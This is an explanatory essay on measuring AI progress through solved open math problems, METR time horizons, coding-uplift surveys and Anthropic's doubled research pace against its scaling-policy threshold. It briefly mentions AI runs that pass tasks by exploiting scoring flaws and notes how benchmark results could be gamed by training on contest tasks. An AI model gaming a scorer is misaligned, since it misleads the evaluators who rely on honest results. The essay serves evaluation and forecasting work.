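Open problems in mathematics come closer to a fixed reference point. Mathematicians posed most of the famous ones long before current models existed, so nobody chose them to separate one model from another. Their solutions couldn't have been in the training data, and a proof is either right or wrong.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than for 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a full year was four. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved in November 2026. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad only 16 months before.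 The Olympiad couldn't have recorded most of the progress since then, because its scores stop at 42.

AI also did not get these results mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than finding a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The count has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that mathematicians and AI solved eight times as many of these problems in six months as in the best previous year, but that doesn't mean AI is eight times better at mathematics than people were. If many problems are of similar difficulty, a small improvement could make them all solvable at once, like the jump in success on tasks with 30 steps.

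A fixed list also has a ceiling. At most 68 of the 100 problems are still open, so at the recent pace they would run out in little more than a year. The easier ones will probably be solved first, and the count may then rise more slowly even as AI continues to improve. A list of 300 or 1,000 problems would last longer, but the added problems would be less well known and might be easier.

The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a company tries and when it publishes. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, and it had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October. Someone who saw only the 372 results couldn't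 tell whether the model usually succeeds or usually fails. A chart of results by publication date would show a large jump on that day, even if the model had gained the ability gradually over several months.

Solved problems also differ in importance. How often papers mention a problem is a reasonable guide to how much mathematicians care about it, but some problems attract attention because they are easy to state. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a different approach, in which mathematicians sort open problems into tiers by significance. The tiers are subjective, but they record differences in importance that a simple count leaves out, and mathematicians assign them before anyone finds a solution.

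Even an important theorem may have no immediate use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, though in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them. Someone who wants to predict AI's effect on jobs or medicine would have to forecast the step from proof to practical use separately, and that step could take much longer than finding the proofs did.

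## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon is easier to grasp than a benchmark score, which has no natural unit, because everyone knows what an hour of work is. According to Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's chart of these horizons helped prompt calls for slower AI development from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

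### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. Version 1.1 of its test, introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

Contractors, who average about five years' experience, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of one times four. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

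Next, METR runs each AI on each task, usually six to eight times, and records every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs where the AI passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, *p*, to the task's human time, *t*. In a March research note, METR (2026) gives the formula as

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\bigr)$$

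Here σ is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, and METR fits *h* and β separately for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It's easier to see how this works with odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 1. Doubling a task's length then halves the odds of success. The AI succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes. Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are.

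The method is a variation on the item response theory behind the ECI that uses the time a task takes people as a stand-in for its difficulty. METR introduced and explained it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Hours are a useful unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

An AI's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the name suggests that the AI can work alone for that long. An AI that completes such a task usually does so several times faster than a person.

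A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds at some of them every time and fails at others every time. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, and found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across the whole data set. An AI's runs at a given task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with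 about 60% if the runs had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests, and it's more useful to know which tasks an AI can do.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but the horizons themselves were very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasters therefore can't infer much from an AI's software horizon about how long a legal or scientific task it could finish.

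### From March 2025 to November 2026

The first version, in March 2025, used 170 tasks. The best horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. An exponential curve fitted these results much better than a straight line.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new tasks changed the trend even though the AIs were largely the same:

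| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set of tasks better overall, but thinks its distribution of difficulty is probably slightly different, which makes the trend slightly different too.

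By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When an AI passes most of the long tasks, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which the AI's success rate drops to half.

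On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is within version 1.1's interval for models since 2023 and longer than its 89-day figure for models since 2024. It therefore isn't evidence of a recent acceleration, but it does suggest that the fast growth has continued to much longer tasks.

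The results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. In one, AIs had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them good enough to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AIs rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

One likely reason is how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer immediately. It's much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

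### How much depends on the doubling time

A seven-month doubling time means that horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year. At 3.6 months, they grow tenfold. To see what this does to a forecast, start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and count a working year as 2,000 hours, which makes a working month about 167:

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
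|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at the faster pace and in early 2028 at the slower one. For year-long tasks, the dates are mid-2028 and early 2030. The difference between the two paces looks small over the next few months, but it shifts the date for year-long tasks by more than a year and a half.

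An error in the starting horizon does less harm. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours instead of 40, the forecast date for reaching any longer horizon, whether a month or a year, moves later by one doubling time. The doubling time therefore matters more than the current horizon for forecasts beyond the next few doublings, and it's also the estimate that the data support best.

### How reliable the hours are

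In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human time for each task as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference in people's working speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

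METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, so if every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every point moves up by the same distance and the slope of the trend line stays the same.

The slope would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have caused such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out. The estimates rise from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings. If METR's times are right for short tasks, but average professionals would need twice as long as METR's figures for the longest ones, the rise would be 8.5 doublings and the doubling time would be about 12% shorter.

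Changing the set of tasks in version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, twice as much as any change in the robustness check. The doubling time is therefore robust to errors in timing people, but less robust to changes in the set of tasks.

METR's research note also regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. It examines several others, mostly using Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the limit of the test:

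| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in human times, by METR's estimate | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Counting people's failed attempts, by ErnestScribbler's estimate | 28 to 47% higher |

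The last row raises horizons because METR's averages include only the people who succeeded. Someone who gave up on a task would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter. Errors in human times can also make the best models' horizons look too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose recorded times are too high. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without timings are within a factor of four. With errors in both directions, it's hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low.

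The shape of the curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those results to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which keeps the predicted success rate on long tasks high. Without those failures, a steeper curve fits better and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A forecaster who saw only the 50% horizon would have concluded that the model was worse, even though its results were strictly better.

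Small groups of tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. Most of the 40% fall for Opus 4.6 came from its high scores on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about the original version, which had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, without making the model better at other long tasks.

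### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Even if METR measured every horizon perfectly, a forecaster would still have to decide how to interpret the differences between them. Lewis, whose essay argues that capability has no good y-axis, points out that on a linear scale a single new version can appear to make more progress than all earlier AI combined. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to hours, this update would have added more than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone who used both models would believe.

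On a logarithmic scale, the same update is slightly more than one doubling out of many, which is easier to believe. But using that scale assumes that a tenfold increase in the horizon is the same amount of progress wherever it starts, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian kept the assumption that longer tasks are at least as hard on average, but estimated the curve's shape from the data.

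Their curve is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it's nearly flat, so tasks that take people 25 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take people three minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried.

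The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the time of GPT-4, and the two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. *BRIDGE* (2026) also found that a straight line explained 81% of the variation in the difficulty of METR's tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a straight line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch.

For forecasters, the more worrying possibility is another flat or steep stretch at longer task lengths. Nobody knows whether a task that takes a person a month is much harder for AI than one that takes a week. If it mostly involves more of the same work, horizons could rise sharply even if models improve little. If month-long projects depend on something that week-long ones don't, such as noticing that the original plan was a mistake, horizons could stall while models keep getting better at everything else.

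Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from its results, without converting it to hours. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of AIs' ability on this set of tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. It is more reliable for tracking the pace of improvement than for judging what a model with a 30-minute horizon can do.

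### Long tasks and hard tasks

Adam Scholl objects to using length as a measure of difficulty, because a task like shovelling earth can take all week without being intellectually hard. He also suggests checking whether a measure of AI's ability to pursue goals helps describe differences between people, the only capable agents we know much about. For example, nobody would explain what set Einstein apart from other physicists by the length of the tasks he could finish.

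AIs may have different limits from people, which weakens the second argument. Working memory is an important constraint on human thinking, but an AI that can process a whole book at once might be limited by something else. Task length could then be a good measure for AI even if it is a poor one for people. METR also excludes work like shovelling by requiring tasks that people can't easily divide up.

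Scholl's broader concern is that METR's tasks are too different from the work that would transform the world, such as making original discoveries. Extending the trend to such work would be like predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

METR tested a milder version of this. Its researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. AIs did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers horizons without slowing their growth. But the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above eight, while writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. The failed attempts to design useful tests of AI are closer to what Scholl has in mind. They don't settle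 the question either, because if the number of useful designs stays at zero, we can't tell from it whether the designs are getting better.

Human time also predicts AI performance poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are only weakly correlated on questions about videos, and a similar result from Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of labour-market tasks. In such fields, a two-hour horizon means very little, because an AI with that horizon may do about as well on ten-minute tasks as on ten-hour ones.

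AI's time horizon can be much longer on test tasks than on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of the best 80% time horizon, inferred from ECI scores, with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. The estimate for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

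These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of staff requests of every length were impossible or too vague, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. But such requests can't easily explain the slower growth, unless they became more common over the summer. The growth figures cover only a few months at one company, so they are weak evidence about the long-run trend, but they are still a good reason not to assume that horizons on real work will double as fast as METR's.

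### Forecasts that suit a time horizon

Time horizons work best for forecasting performance on tasks like METR's over the next year or two. Take the earlier forecast that METR will publish a 50% horizon of at least 160 hours by the end of 2027. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach about 520 hours by then if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 150 if it doubled every seven. If METR timed its tasks again and found that the starting figure should have been 17 hours, the results would be about 230 and 65. With either starting figure, the horizon passes 160 hours only at the faster pace, though the slower pace falls just short from 40 hours. Most recent evidence favours the faster pace, so models will more likely than not reach the threshold, provided METR can measure tasks that long.

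Changes between versions of the test can also make a forecast hard to grade. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The working week in November's update is at the upper end of that range. But Cotra made the forecast before METR added the new tasks, and version 1.1 had already shown how much changing the tasks can move a model's estimate. Anyone grading the forecast has to decide whether a result on the new tasks counts.

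Forecasts about reliability need the 80% horizon, because the 50% horizon can be many times longer (about ten times for Opus 4.6). A company that wants to hand over day-long software projects and have most of them succeed will therefore have to wait until well after the 50% horizon reaches a day. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about a year to grow tenfold.

Someone forecasting the automation of AI research could use METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to complete a month-long coding project with clear instructions and a way to check the result. The trend doesn't measure whether AI can choose which project is worth a month of work. The scores METR's researchers give to AI-designed tests are more relevant to that question than task length, but nobody has published enough of them to show a trend.

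## Measuring AI by its effect on work, revenue and research

A forecaster can measure what AI does for the people and companies that use it, instead of testing it on sample tasks. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added two more measures. One is coding uplift, which is how many times faster the company's engineers work with AI than without it. The other is the company's revenue.

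### Three ways to date an Automated Coder

The group's model measures capability in effective compute, so its forecast date for an Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute one would need. In the original version, the forecasters guessed an Automated Coder's time horizon, and the model converted that into effective compute and then into a date. Lifland and colleagues see two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon to use, and perhaps no finite horizon would be long enough. People also disagree about how much the growth of horizons will speed up as effective compute rises, and different answers lead to very different dates.

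Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 50% time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work as on METR's. An AI with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of 800 hours on easily checked tasks and 13 to 20 hours on a company's own tasks. An Automated Coder would have to handle all three kinds of task.

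Coding uplift is closer to the event being forecast, since an AI that could replace a company's engineers should also make them much faster. Kokotajlo guesses that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x, and the median in the group's full model is 32x. Guesses about the corresponding time horizon vary far more. Lifland and colleagues therefore give uplift the most weight, although they admit that time horizons are easier to measure.

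A reader of the AI Futures Project's post made the good point that even a huge uplift doesn't show that a company could do without its engineers. If AI makes each engineer 20 times as productive but gets stuck whenever nobody directs it, firing them all would bring the work to a halt. The full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, so that none will still need a human. That may well be right, but a forecaster can't confirm it from the uplift figures and would also want evidence of how much AI does unsupervised.

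Revenue is a useful measure because companies already track it and customers have little reason to pay for a model that only does well on tests. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The ECI was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so a forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder would bring in ten times the current revenue would expect one in about a year. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they use a rate of five- to sevenfold a year, at which a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months.

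The main problem is choosing the revenue level, because nothing ties a particular sum to the point where engineers become unnecessary. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. A company could double its sales by moving chips from research to serving customers, without improving its model.

The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the group. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without first working out the results. But the methods are only partly independent. Each one sets only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then projects when AI will reach that level, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together. The authors also say that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland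 had seen results from a simple uplift model before choosing some of the inputs.

The forecasters disagreed with each other much more. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The choice of observable apparently mattered less than who chose the numbers. All three dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they could not be graded if a government slowed it down.

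### A model with three numbers

The simple uplift model takes only three inputs: the uplift today, the uplift of an Automated Coder and a doubling time. What doubles is the uplift minus one. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI adds. If today's uplift is *U*<sub>0</sub>, the target is *U*\* and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

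Kokotajlo's estimates are 2x today, 20x for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. The part that AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
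|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.66 | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.89 | April 2030 |

The forecast date is very sensitive to the starting uplift when that uplift is small, and less sensitive to the target. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds only three and a half months. An engineer would barely notice the difference between starting uplifts of 1.04x and 1.2x, but it moves the date by nearly a year because the gain over no uplift is five times as large (0.2 instead of 0.04).

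The 1.04x in the table comes from an experiment by METR, while the 4x and the 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x, and about seven months later the average was 4x. The uplift above 1x had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true doubling time was longer.

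If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, because the reported gain doubles as fast as the real one. But the starting value would be too high. If they report three times the true gain, a real 2x looks like 4x, and with a five-month doubling time the forecast date would be about eight months too early. The two surveys may also not be comparable, which is a bigger worry. The earlier figure is a median for staff selected from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean.

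### What staff report and what experiments find

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) then ran a larger experiment with newer tools and published the results in February, along with reasons not to trust them. The 57 developers listed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The ten developers who had taken part in the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x. The newcomers took 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

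These figures are probably too low, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI never entered the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and finding willing participants gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Others worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

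METR's November pilot avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The uplift of 1.8x is relative to people with Opus 4.6, not people with no AI. A series of such comparisons could show how fast uplift is growing, which is one of the inputs the three-parameter model needs, but not the present level of uplift.

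Surveys are easier to run, and companies rely on them. In May METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that people have a poor record at answering such questions.

The amount of code people produce offers a third kind of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for all of a researcher's work. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

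$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time spent on coding.

The gain in total output is between 2.7x and 3x, regardless of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to the other work, so AI must be making them about 23x faster at coding for code output still to have risen eightfold. If it's a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, and a speed-up of about 5x is enough.

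The estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 data, developers wrote more lines per change when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2x after correcting for that and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and notes that others at METR disagree.

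Any estimate from just under 2x to 4x could be defended for the second quarter of 2026. Varying only this estimate across that range moves the three-parameter model's forecast date for the Automated Coder by eight months or more.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Someone interested in the automation of AI research could measure the pace of AI progress instead of researchers' productivity. The pace of progress is how fast overall capability improves, relative to an earlier period. METR tried to measure it during eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and records of how employees used AI, and held about 15 interviews.

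Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most of the public evidence is from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

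Including unreleased models changed this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7x. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with progress at the usual rate before and after it.

When Mythos Preview came out, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might have come from Anthropic catching up after lagging behind on the ECI, or from an unusually large amount of training computation that it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Catching up is harder to rule out, because the acceleration was only 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older scores understate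 what its models could do, which would exaggerate the improvement, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the attribution. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

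### Anthropic's threshold

The result matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is a doubling of the pace, which Cotra thinks the company has already reached.

In April Anthropic said that it was well short of such a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was running at 1.97 times the old rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks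 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October depends partly on how one reads the rule. Cotra reads it as requiring that total progress double and that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's estimate is enough for that. The estimate falls short if AI's own contribution must double the pace, because with a total of 1.9x, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, which would raise the pace to about 1.7x.

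The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average over the previous 19 months, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was a fifth higher than the average, 1.9x becomes 1.6x. A company that wants to use a threshold to settle arguments should specify the baseline period and index version before the results come in.

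### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

AI research mostly improves algorithms, but effective compute also depends on training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year and training computation still contributes one, algorithmic progress has to triple, from one unit to three. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the progress at the start, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

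Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments are about equally important, so that with the same computation

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour}}$$

A company needs four times as much labour to double the rate and nine times as much to triple it. This gives a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x.

Finally, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary labour speed-up may be about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less. A 10x speed-up means that a researcher gets through ten days of their own work in one day, which is usually more than a ten-person team gets done in that time.

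In July Kwa had calculated that a labour speed-up of only 3.5x would be enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. Kwa's formula, which comes from Greenblatt, differs from Cotra's mainly because it skips the first step of separating training computation from algorithms and applies the doubling directly to research output. It also gives labour a slightly higher weight, 0.55 instead of 0.5. With that weight, tripling algorithmic progress would take a speed-up of about 7x. Both formulas are simple and untested at such speeds, and their results vary a lot with the assumptions.

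| Quantity | What gets larger or faster | Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | Code merged per person per day | 8x in spring |
| Labour uplift | All of a researcher's work | About 2.5x in spring; about 10x in autumn, by another method |
| Algorithmic progress | Gains in effective compute from better algorithms | 2x to 3x in autumn |
| Pace of progress | Overall capability | About 2x in autumn |

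News reports and arguments often call any of these "the AI speed-up", and confusing them can shift a forecast by more than a year. Suppose someone hears in November that AI has made Anthropic twice as fast and enters 2x as the starting uplift in the three-parameter model. The model then predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive in August 2028. If the labour speed-up behind that doubling is actually 10x, and coding uplift is at least as high, the predicted date is April 2027 or earlier.

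Cotra notes that 10x is close to the figure of about 12x that Anthropic's staff report. But the 12x comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Its agreement with the 10x shouldn't add much confidence, because the 10x comes from a rough calculation that could easily have given 5x or 20x. An employee can also feel 12 times faster without the company gaining much, for example because every experiment still has to wait for a training run.

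### What a doubled pace means on an arbitrary scale

"Twice as fast" refers to distances between models on the AECI, and as with the ECI, those distances depend on an assumed curve. When METR changed the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It's therefore unclear from the scores alone whether the acceleration was slight or a near tripling, and METR's belief in a figure near two depends heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

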